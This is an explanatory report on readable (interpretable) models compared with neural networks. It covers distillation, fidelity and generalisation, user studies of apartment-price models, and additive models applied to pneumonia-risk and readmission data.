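# Simple readable models: their accuracy cost and when they generalise as well as neural networks

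## What a readable model is and how it is compared with a network

A readable model is a predictive model whose whole computation a person can follow, such as a short list of rules or a formula with three terms. Most of the research literature calls it an interpretable model. People usually compare it with a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions and can have from a few hundred to many billions of weights. Anyone who has the network's file can inspect every weight, but the automatic fitting procedure does nothing to keep the weights meaningful, and reading them does not reveal why one patient got a high risk score and the next patient a low one.

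People accept this because networks fit complicated patterns well. Since at least the mid-1990s, researchers have tried using smaller models, either to replace a network or to explain what it does. This work raises the questions of how much accuracy the smaller model loses and how to interpret occasional reports that it predicts new cases better than the network it came from. The answers depend on exactly what is being compared, which is easy to confuse.

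### Seven families

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one with domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. Someone who can follow the whole model can check it against what they know of the subject, notice a rule that makes no sense and correct it. The table shows the main families of interpretable model on an invented task, predicting how many minutes a bicycle courier will need or whether the parcel will be late.

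| Family | Tiny example | Usual measure of size |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | minutes = 4 × kilometres + 0.5 × traffic lights + 3 if it rains | inputs with a non-zero weight |
| Scoring table | over 5 km: 2 points; rain: 1 point; more than ten lights: 1 point; late at 3 points or more | lines in the table |
| Rule list | if over 8 km, late; otherwise, if rain and more than ten lights, late; otherwise on time | rules and conditions |
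| Decision tree | Rain? If yes, late when over 4 km; if no, late when over 8 km | nodes, leaves or depth |
| Additive model | minutes = a curve for distance + a curve for the hour of day, with humps at 8:00 and 17:00 | curves and two-input terms |
| Formula | minutes = 60 × kilometres ÷ (18 − headwind in km/h) | operations and constants |
| Program | for each street on the route, add its length divided by the riding speed; if it ends at a red light, add 40 seconds | lines or instructions |

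A scoring table is a weighted sum with small whole-number weights. Its appeal, according to *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013), is that users only have to add, subtract and multiply a few numbers. Formulas often come from symbolic regression, which searches algebraic expressions for one that is short and fits well. A program that picks actions for an agent, such as a simulated car, is called a programmatic policy.

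The families suit different kinds of data. Rudin and colleagues recommend trees and rule lists for categories that interact in complicated ways, and additive models for continuous measurements such as those in large sets of medical records. None of the families suits raw images well. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a reader learns little from a model that uses only five pixels, even though it is small.

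### How small is readable

The strictest test of readability is simulatability, which *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) defines as a person being able to take an input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. Decomposability is weaker and requires only that each part make sense by itself. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) says that symbolic regression aims at simulatability, while additive models are decomposable. Hardly anyone can add up the curves of a twenty-variable additive model in their head, but a doctor can look at the curve for age and say if it seems wrong.

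Researchers can test simulatability on people, as *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. Mostly they count things instead, and the count goes straight into the training. For a decision tree, the methods that Rudin and colleagues describe minimise

average error on the training data + C × number of leaves,

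where the user picks C. With C = 0.01, and error meaning the share of wrong predictions, an extra leaf has to fix more than 1% of the training cases to pay for itself. The case for counting is partly psychological, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. It is also easier to spot a typing error among five inputs than among a hundred.

Counts can mislead, though. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 leaves, far too many to read, but each prediction takes only ten steps. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* raises this mismatch and concludes that no family of models is readable at every size, because a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact network. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) proposes a hard limit of a linear regression on two variables or a tree of depth two with four leaves.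 This limit is strict enough to exclude the three-line scoring table, though the courier tree above meets it.

Even when a model passes, a reader who can do its arithmetic may misunderstand what its weights mean. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of flu risk and vaccination, where the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

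### Two routes and two uses

One way to get a readable model is to train it directly on the data. The other goes through a network. In distillation, a researcher first trains the network, the teacher, and then trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs or some of its internal quantities. The teacher's outputs carry more than the true answers do. Two parcels may both have arrived late, while the teacher gave one a 97% chance of lateness and the other 55%, and the student gets to see that difference. A common training objective is

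α × T² × (mismatch with the teacher) + (1 − α) × (mismatch with the true answers),

where α sets how much the teacher counts and T, the temperature, flattens both models' probabilities before the comparison so that the smaller ones carry more weight. The factor T² keeps the two parts on a similar scale.

Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, separate translations of the whole network from local approximations, which copy it only for a small region of inputs. This difference affects what a quoted accuracy means. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, predicted the fuel economy of cars from eight features. A single linear model for all cars had a squared error of 10.81, compared with 5.25 for the teacher, a pretrained black-box model. Their method reached 5.59 by fitting a separate linear model for each car, using the teacher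 to determine which training cars count as similar and pulling the result towards the teacher's prediction. This is nearly as accurate as the teacher, but it produces one small model per car, and predicting a new car's fuel economy requires running the teacher first.

People also want a readable model for two purposes. They may want it to replace the network, in which case it has to predict the world correctly. Rudin and colleagues see no evidence that this generally sacrifices accuracy, though many others would dispute that. Alternatively, they may want it to explain the network, in which case it has to match the network's outputs, including its mistakes. Ras and colleagues describe the explanation drawn from a student as a hypothesis about why the network gave its answer. That seems the right level of confidence, because two models can agree on every test case and reach their answers by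 different steps. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) similarly distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI system produces its outputs. For example, a formula for planetary motion can be good even if the network that suggested it worked in some other way.

Rudin and colleagues oppose any use of a readable model to explain a network in high-stakes decisions. They argue that an explanation that matched the network perfectly could replace it. When the match is imperfect, someone looking at a strange prediction cannot easily tell whether the network or the explanation is wrong.

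### Three comparisons

A distilled student's accuracy can be compared with its teacher's and with that of the same kind of model trained without a teacher. Its predictions can also be compared with the teacher's case by case. Suh and Jha (2026) report both accuracy comparisons in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*. Their student is a circuit of AND, OR and similar gates that ends in a count of votes for each class. It can be small enough to trace by hand, although some of their circuits have thousands of operations. On 20 public datasets, they trained a conventional network, a logic network without a teacher, and logic networks under four variants of distillation. The scores below are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy within each class, in per cent.

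| Dataset | Teacher | Logic network alone | Best of four distilled versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 83.8 | 79.7 | 86.6 |
| Liver | 79.3 | 59.4 | 74.9 |
| Stroke | 94.9 | 77.3 | 75.4 |

On Heart, the student did better than its teacher. On Liver, it did worse than the teacher but still gained more than 15 points from distillation. On Stroke, all four variants did worse than no distillation.

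The last column overstates the method's accuracy because it reports the best of four test scores. On Heart, the other three variants scored 75.7, 79.7 and 82.2. Over all 20 datasets, Suh and Jha's results average 76.9 for the logic network alone and 79.9 for the best of four. Using any one variant throughout gives an average between 76.4 and 77.9. So at least two thirds of the apparent gain comes from picking the best variant by its test score. A fair comparison would have picked it using separate validation data.

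A particle physics study has a cleaner design, although its students are small networks and not readable. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) paired each of six teachers with each of five students to recognise particle sprays from top quarks. They fixed the distillation settings in advance and also trained every student without a teacher. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random top-quark spray above a random background one. In all 30 pairs, the student scored higher with the teacher than without one, and all five students of the weakest teacher beat that teacher.

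All five students scored above their teacher after distillation, but two of them had already done so when trained alone, so their win owes at least as much to their own design. Seeing this requires the scores of students trained alone. The plain transformer, a standard network type, is the better evidence that distillation can lift a student past its teacher. It scored 0.98512 alone and 0.98617 after distillation, while its teacher scored 0.98571. Agarwal and colleagues attribute such wins to the true answers, which the student also sees, and to the softened teacher outputs, which discourage overconfidence.

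Those figures depend on how well the undistilled model was fitted. Rudin and colleagues show two decision trees for the same small benchmark. A standard method, which picks one split at a time and never revises it, produced a tree with 16 leaves and 69.4% test accuracy. A search for the best balance of accuracy and size produced one with nine leaves and 73.2%. If a distilled tree scored three points higher than the 16-leaf tree, that would not show that the teacher helped, because the better search gained 3.8 points without one.

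The remaining comparison is fidelity, which is how often, or how closely, the student's predictions match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right. High fidelity is only a loose guide to the student's accuracy, though people often take it as a sign that the student is about as accurate as the teacher. Suppose a task has two classes, the teacher is right on 92% of cases, and the student agrees with it on 95%. Out of 1,000 cases, the teacher gets 920 right and the student differs on 50. With only two possible answers, exactly one model is right on each of those 50, so the student could get anywhere from 870 to 970 cases right.

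- If the teacher is right on all 50, the student loses 50 correct answers and ends at 870, or 87%.
- If the teacher is wrong on all 50, the student gains 50 and ends at 970, or 97%.

Anything in between is possible, and the student beats the teacher when more than 25 of the 50 disagreements fall on the teacher's mistakes. This does not happen by luck. The teacher makes only 80 mistakes in 1,000, so if the disagreements fell at random, about four would land on a mistake and 46 on a correct answer, and the student's accuracy would be about 87.8%. When a student does beat its teacher, there should be an explanation for why it disagreed mostly where the teacher was wrong.

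*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) also notes that a student that matched its teacher perfectly could not outperform it. The accuracies of two models limit how often they can agree. Models with accuracies of 55% and 95% can agree on at most 60% of cases, while models with 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70%, even if neither was distilled from the other. Some agreement therefore arises only because both models are right. To account for this, Stanton and colleagues distil a second student from an independently trained teacher. If that student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement reflects general accuracy, not copying of the first teacher in particular.

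In experiments with image classifiers, higher fidelity, meaning closer copying of the teacher, lowered the student's accuracy when teacher and student were identical networks, but raised it slightly when the teacher was a group of three. Later findings are also mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong link between fidelity and the gain from distillation on small datasets, while *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak one in language models. Neither fidelity nor accuracy can therefore be reliably inferred from the other. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that distillation always loses something, and that researchers should report what a student has lost for its intended use.

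### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Accuracy on the training data is not enough to judge a model. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) points out that a look-up table of the training data scores perfectly on those data but can't predict anything else. People want a model to generalise, which means performing well on data outside the training set. They usually test this on a random part of the data that they kept out of training. This test is in-distribution, because the test and training cases come from the same source. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as data from another hospital, heavier objects or a new race track.

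Once a model is in use, the data it receives often become less like the data it was trained on. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of credit scores, which can rest on quite simple models. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending as before, which makes the ratio a worse predictor of repayment. Testing on a random split of old records would not reveal this problem, which affects readable models as much as any others.

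The standard statistical account of why a restricted model might lose on familiar data and win on unfamiliar data splits the error in two. Imagine repeating the whole exercise many times with fresh training samples. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much the predictions scatter from one sample to the next. For squared error,

expected error = bias² + variance + noise,

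where the noise is whatever no model could predict. A restricted model can take few shapes, so it tends to have more bias. It also has little room to chase accidents in the sample, so it has less variance. With plenty of training data the network's variance on familiar cases is small, and its low bias wins.

Outside the range of the training data, a simple model can be more accurate than a flexible one. Suppose someone hangs weights of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 kg from a spring whose extension increases linearly with weight. They measure each extension with a typical error of 1 mm, then fit a line and a cubic by least squares. At 5 kg the line has a standard error of 0.3 mm and the cubic 0.5 mm, a difference that hardly anybody would notice on a random test split. At 20 kg the standard errors are 1.5 mm and 40 mm. Neither curve is biased, because a straight line is a special case of a cubic,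 so the difference is entirely due to variance.

Neural networks differ from cubics in that they lean towards smooth functions, so, as Gambhir and colleagues note, their number of weights overstates how erratic they are. How large a given network's errors are outside its training data has to be found by experiment. The line also keeps its advantage only while its assumption holds. If the spring starts to give way at 15 kg, the line is badly wrong at 20 kg, and more measurements below 10 kg will not fix it. A reader can sometimes see from a formula where it will fail. In Newton's law of gravity, the force grows without limit as the distance shrinks to zero, and Gambhir and colleagues use it as their example of a model whose form lets people see where to stop using it.

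## Apartment prices: can people use a simple model?

The case for readable models usually assumes that people use a model better when they can follow it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this assumption on 3,800 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They ran four experiments and preregistered each one, meaning that they put their hypotheses on record before collecting data. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. The smaller version of the model was

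price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

A larger version added six more inputs, including the number of bedrooms and the maintenance fee. Both explained 82% of the variance in prices.

The first experiment split 1,250 participants at random into five groups. Four groups got price predictions from a model with either two or eight inputs. For each model, one group saw the coefficients and another saw only a black box. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. With one exception, the researchers used apartments for which the two models predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000, so the four groups with a model got practically the same advice, presented in different ways.

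After ten practice apartments, participants priced twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments each had one bedroom but an unusual number of bathrooms. One was a real apartment with two bathrooms, which sold for $649,000. The two-input model priced it at $1,190,000, because it adds $350,000 for a second bathroom no matter how few people live there. The researchers invented the other, which had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million.

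### What the participants did

Participants who saw the two-input formula were much better than the others at guessing the price the model would predict. The reported test statistic corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Participants who saw all eight coefficients did worst.

On the ten ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have made smaller errors by following it more closely. Participants who saw the two-input formula followed it no more closely than those with the eight-input black box followed theirs. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one. Participants without a model made larger errors than those who had one.

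The invented apartment was a test of whether people noticed a large mistake. Participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who did not. The published variance tables imply a difference of about $37,000, which is small next to $1.5 million but in the wrong direction. In the second experiment, which cut all prices to a tenth to resemble those elsewhere in the United States, the same calculation gives $6,700, equivalent to $67,000 at New York prices. For the real two-bathroom apartment, seeing the coefficients did not significantly change how far people moved from the model's price, but those who saw them gave estimates further from the true price.

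| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Guessing the model's price | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting it on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | none | best with the two-input formula | no significant difference | worse with coefficients shown |
| 2 | 750 | prices cut to a tenth | best with the two-input formula | no significant difference | worse with coefficients shown |
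| 3 | 1,000 | own estimate before seeing the model | not tested | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | no guessing step; half got a warning | not tested | not reported | worse with coefficients shown, unless warned |

### Why understanding the model did not help

A person can work out that the formula gives $1,516,000 without knowing whether anyone would pay that much. To improve on a prediction, they have to know when it is wrong, which usually takes information that the model lacks or uses badly. The version of the paper published in 2021 connects this to what decision researchers call the broken leg problem. A model may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction.

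Guessing the model's price correctly may even have made participants' own estimates worse, because people tend to stay near a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Participants with the formula correctly worked out the model's inflated price, and that number was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. Participants with a black box seem to have wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so the guess on their screen was too low.

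The third experiment fits this account. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they knew that there would be a model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far they moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first guesses $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between the two-input formula and the eight-input black box. Showing the coefficients also no longer made people worse at correcting the mistake.

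In the fourth experiment, which dropped the guessing step, participants who saw the coefficients still corrected the model less, so anchoring on one's own guess cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also suggest information overload, where the displayed numbers distract people from the odd apartment. When they added a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, they no longer found a significant effect of showing the coefficients.

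The evidence that too much detail hid the mistake is weaker than it may seem. The fourth experiment used only the two-input formula, which puts three numbers on the screen. If detail were the problem, people should have corrected the mistake less often with eight coefficients than with two, but the number of inputs had no strong effect. The message also asked participants to take the odd layout into account, which would help whatever the cause. Perhaps a price looks more justified when people can see the calculation behind it. Before the first experiment, the researchers had considered that people might follow a model more because they understood it. They did not record what participants looked at, so their data cannot separate these explanations.

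Either way, they suggest practical remedies, such as asking people for their own estimate first or using a second model to flag unusual cases.

### Which kinds of complexity slow readers

The apartment experiments varied only the number of inputs. Lage, Chen and colleagues varied the structure of rule sets in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). They wrote rules by hand about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens needed, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and kept 367, excluding most of the others for failing practice questions. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, to check one they were given, or to decide whether a change in the inputs would change the recommendation.

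New concepts slowed people most. For example, a rule set might define "bad day" as "raining and tired" and then use it in later rules. Each additional concept added about six seconds to an answer, while each additional line added about one. Going from one concept to five therefore added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. Using the same input in several rules had no significant effect, although designers of rule-learning methods had tried to avoid this.

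Readers also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when its conditions were written out each time. This is surprising, because programmers name things to make long programs easier to follow. Lage and colleagues suggest that a separate definition may make the rules harder to scan. Their rule sets were short and used each named concept only twice, so names might help in a longer program.

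None of these kinds of complexity significantly reduced accuracy. That may be because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and had already excluded many who struggled. In pilot studies, asking people to hurry made them much less accurate. However, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found that its 1,000 participants made more mistakes as the number of operations needed to run a model increased, both when working out its output and when answering "what if" questions. The readers of the alien rules answered "what if" questions more slowly and less accurately than questions that only required applying the rules.

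### Recent studies of trees, weights and rules

Research comparing forms of readable model has not found one that is best for everyone. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, trained networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six inputs, then asked 340 people to predict the networks' answers with help from either a small decision tree or a weighted sum. Both the tree and the sum approximated the network and gave the same answer as it did on 90% of the test cases. A person who applied either one perfectly would therefore have scored 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

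With the tree on the screen, participants scored 78.7% on mushrooms and 74.8% on wine. The tree had at most three questions to follow, but these scores were still 11 to 15 points below what participants would have got by following it correctly. When they had to remember the tree, they scored 63.9% on both. The weighted sum was easier to remember: on wine, participants who had learned the weights scored 72.3% without seeing them. On mushrooms, where the inputs have less linear effects, participants scored only 65.6% even with the weights on the screen.

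Bin Rawshan and colleagues also asked participants to change one input so that the network would give a different answer. On the wine data, participants given weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and those given trees 26.8%. Model size had no significant effect, but the researchers compared only trees of depth two and three, and sums with three and six weights. That range is narrower than the two versus eight coefficients in the apartment experiments, and much narrower than the difference between a readable and an unreadable model.

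*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) reports much better comprehension for models that assess loans and detect fraud in online shopping. It tested a formula and three simplified rules, and between 92% and 100% of answers were correct for each. However, participants only had to say how a stated condition affected the prediction, which is easier than working out the prediction itself. The forms differed more in popularity than in comprehension. Finance and risk staff chose a "directional" rule in 57% of cases, while AI researchers chose point-based versions in 72%. Neither group often chose the original formula.

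Developers also have to choose among additive models, because several can predict about equally well but have different curves. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) proposes adapting the choice to each user. This proposal and the preferences of finance staff and AI researchers suggest that developers should test a readable model with the people who will use it, since developers' own sense of what is clear may be unreliable.

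Mechanical Turk workers have little at stake, so a study done inside a company is a useful addition. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared two models that advised employees of a large fashion business. The employees were more likely to accept advice from the model they could not interpret, according to Brown at the MIT Sloan School of Management. A readable model can therefore lose some of its value if people overrule it when it is right.

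### Reading a model to check and repair it

The apartment experiments are not strong evidence against using readable models for expert audit. The participants were laypeople who saw one case at a time and had to notice a problem while estimating a price. An auditor can study the whole model for hours before anyone uses it, and can bring knowledge of the subject. For instance, doctors reading a pneumonia model could see that it counted asthma as lowering the risk of death and recognise that as dangerous.

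Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make this point themselves and give a small example. They designed the odd apartments by reading their own formula and seeing that it put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms. They add that this would have been harder with a black box. It would not have been much harder with only two inputs, since anyone could enter one, two and three bathrooms and see the price rise by $350,000 each time. But a model with dozens of interacting inputs has far too many combinations to try.

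A readable model is also easier to correct. Suppose an auditor decides that the formula should count no more bathrooms than bedrooms, with a minimum of one. The estimate for the real two-bathroom apartment falls from $1,190,000 to $840,000, and the error falls from $541,000 to $191,000. One apartment isn't enough to show that the new rule is good, but the auditor knows exactly what has changed and can test it on other sales.

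The alternative is to keep a black box and audit it through explanations of its predictions. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) finds that this can work well, since new predictors built from the explanations alone came close to the black box on its datasets. The black box was somewhat more accurate than an additive model trained directly on the data. It ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the additive model.

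But an explanation can be wrong even when the model works correctly. During development, the researchers misread the output of LIME, a method that fits a small linear model around each prediction, and this reversed the direction of every explanation. They caught the error and now have an automatic test for it. An auditor reading the apartment formula does not face this particular risk, because the formula's coefficients produce the prices.

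## Pneumonia risk: additive models against networks on tables of data

The pneumonia model with the dangerous asthma pattern comes from a project on hospital costs in the mid-1990s. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) wrote that the ideal model would use a few key findings and be simple enough for a doctor to work out on paper.

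The data covered 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, with 46 or 47 facts about each, such as age, blood pressure and X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died. The project trained its models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

Accuracy was a poor way to judge models of pneumonia risk. When Ambrosino and colleagues weighted missed deaths and false alarms equally, their rule-learning program classified 89.9% of test patients correctly by labelling almost everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. When they weighted a missed death 30 times as heavily as a false alarm, the program labelled 35% of patients low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died. This was the 1% death rate the project's doctors wanted, but accuracy fell to 44.6% because most of the patients labelled high risk survived.

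### How much better the network was

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the project's most accurate models. Accuracy here means AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor. On one set of patients, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, scored 0.77. On the set of 14,199 patients, the networks led by only about 0.02.

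The lead looks even smaller in the project's own comparison. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) tested eight methods by counting how many patients died among those each method ranked as lowest risk. The methods' error rates were within one percentage point of each other whether they selected 10% of patients or 60%. When they selected about 30%, every method had an error rate below 1.5%.

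A difference of one percentage point still matters at that level. Thirty per cent of the test patients is about 1,300 people, so an error rate of 0.5% means 7 deaths and 1.5% means 20. The comparison may also have overstated logistic regression's accuracy, because the researchers who built that model had used the test patients when choosing its inputs. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, 2005), a later and smaller study of death and severe complications, ranked a network first among 11 models.

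### The asthma pattern

According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule learner produced a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their risk below that of other patients.

The project needed to predict how asthmatics would do at home. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics die in intensive care and 20% would die without it. The records contain only the 5%, which is below the average of 11%, so a model that fits them well will recommend sending asthmatics home. A random test split can't expose the mistake, because the asthmatics in the test set went to intensive care too.

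Ambrosino and colleagues had warned that a model trained only on inpatients depends on the assumption that people who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home. They planned to check this assumption with data that included outpatients.

The researchers assumed that the networks had picked up the asthma pattern as well. They could have fixed this by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatics, but they worried that there might be similar patterns nobody had thought to look for. For example, if pregnant women also got more intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. They therefore chose logistic regression, even though it was less accurate. Its weight for asthma was also wrong, but anyone could see and change it.

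Caruana worked on the original project, so this is a participant's account. It was written two decades later, gives no figures on how many asthmatics went to intensive care, and doesn't mention anyone testing the networks for the asthma pattern. The researchers could easily have done so by changing whether each test patient was recorded as asthmatic and comparing the predictions. A readable model has a real advantage in the harder problem of finding patterns they did not suspect.

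### Fitting an additive model with pairs

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same patients with an additive model that includes a few two-input terms:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

Here p is the probability of death and b is a baseline. Each f is a curve, or two values for a yes-or-no input, and each g is a grid of values that a reader can view as a heat map. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so a term that adds 1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

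The method builds the curves out of many small decision trees, roughly as follows.

1. Start with every curve flat, so that all patients get the average risk.
2. Fit a small tree to the current errors using age alone, and add a fraction of its output to the age curve.
3. Do the same for every other input, and go round again many times. The small steps gradually add up to a detailed curve.
4. Rank all pairs of inputs by how much they would reduce the remaining errors, and add terms for the best ones. Tests on held-out parts of the training data determine how many to add.
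5. Repeat the fitting on random resamples of the patients and average the results. The spread shows how uncertain each part of a curve is.

Finally, the researchers shift each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, and adjust the baseline to compensate. The pneumonia model has 56 terms in all, one for each of its 46 inputs and one for each of 10 pairs of inputs, out of 1,035 possible pairs.

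A prediction is then simple arithmetic. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. The age curve adds 0.35 at 86, so an 86-year-old whose other terms sum to zero has a total of −1.85 and a 14% risk. For someone under 50 whose other terms also sum to zero, the age curve adds −0.27 and the risk is 8%.

### Results on pneumonia and readmission

Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to a large hospital within 30 days of leaving it. They trained on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012, with 3,956 inputs per patient, and tested on 100,823 patients from 2013. The table gives the AUC for both tasks. A random forest averages many decision trees. LogitBoost is a form of boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

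| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs did as well as the black boxes on both tasks. Its lead on pneumonia is too small to mean much. With 451 deaths in the test set, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.01, although some of that error cancels when the models are compared, because every model was tested on the same patients. The readmission result is stronger evidence, since the test set is much larger and comes from a later year.

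The table doesn't include a neural network, but adding the networks' old lead of 0.02 over logistic regression to the logistic regression score gives about 0.86, the same as the additive model. The abstract of a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, also describes the additive model as being as accurate as the best of the old networks. On noisy data, many different models often score about equally, and one of them may be readable.

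Much of the additive model's gain over logistic regression came from the shapes of its curves. For logistic regression, doctors in the 1990s had divided each measurement into ranges, such as ages 64 to 68. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, most of its lead.

### Reading and editing the curves

The new model had the asthma pattern too. A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because every term averages zero, deleting one doesn't shift the overall level of the predictions.

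Deleting the asthma term after training can work better than leaving asthma out from the start, because a model trained without it may learn part of the pattern from related inputs such as wheezing. Either way, the doctor can't learn from the records how high to set the risk for asthmatics at home. The edited model will probably also score slightly worse on the test set, because the asthmatics in that set did survive more often.

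The other curves also contained suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk too, perhaps because these patients got earlier or more intensive care. Caruana and colleagues say that both patterns went unnoticed in the original project.

The heart-rate curve revealed a problem with the data. It covers rates between 40 and 120, but no patient has a recorded rate in that range, and 91% have a rate of zero. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, as Cooper and colleagues had explained in 1997.

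The age curve is flat up to 50, rises steeply from the late sixties and has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second may be due to chance in the sample. They also caution against interpreting the curves as causal effects, since a curve, like the weight on flu vaccination, depends on which other inputs the model includes.

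Nobody can inspect the readmission model in this way, because it has more than 4,000 terms. A doctor can instead sort the terms for one patient by how much each adds to the risk. For a patient with a predicted readmission risk of 93%, the six largest terms were all for drugs, several of them used in chemotherapy. Together they add 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 4.7. (Caruana and colleagues say they triple the odds, which is too low.) Sorting the terms explains a single prediction well, but a harmful pattern that affects few patients could go unnoticed among thousands of curves.

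### Turning curves into code

A curve made of thousands of small steps is easy to plot but too long to write down. In *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code*, Ravina, Sterling and colleagues (2021) copy an additive model's curves one at a time, replacing each with a few straight segments.

For each curve, their program collects the teacher's output at the input values in the training data. It chooses up to 100 places where the new curve might bend. It adds bends one by one, each time picking the place that most reduces the squared difference from the teacher's curve. It then tries moving each bend until no move reduces the difference further.

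One of their examples predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In simplified notation and with rounded numbers, part of it reads:

```
score = curve(age:            18 → 3.13,  21 → 0.59,  46 → −0.72)
      + curve(prior offences:  0 → −0.84,  1 → −0.45, 38 → 2.15)
      + curve(length of stay:  0 → −0.19,  3 → −0.04,  4 → 0.24)
      + ...
```

The program interpolates between the listed points and holds the curve flat beyond the last one, so everyone aged 46 or over gets −0.72 for age. A reviewer who thinks prior offences should count for less can edit the 2.15, and ordinary version control will record the change.

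Ravina and colleagues tested the method on four data sets. Their results allow the three comparisons from the start of this report, plus one with a black-box model, a forest of boosted trees that can combine inputs freely. The curves in the distilled code and the directly trained curves each have five segments.

| Task and measure | Black box | Additive teacher | Distilled code | Same kind of curves trained directly |
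|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, AUC | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| Credit risk score, error (lower is better) | 3.128 | 3.495 | 3.494 | 3.643 |
| Web search, ranking quality | 0.485 | 0.442 | 0.441 | 0.405 |
| Chrome Web Store, ranking quality | 0.461 | 0.460 | 0.454 | 0.448 |

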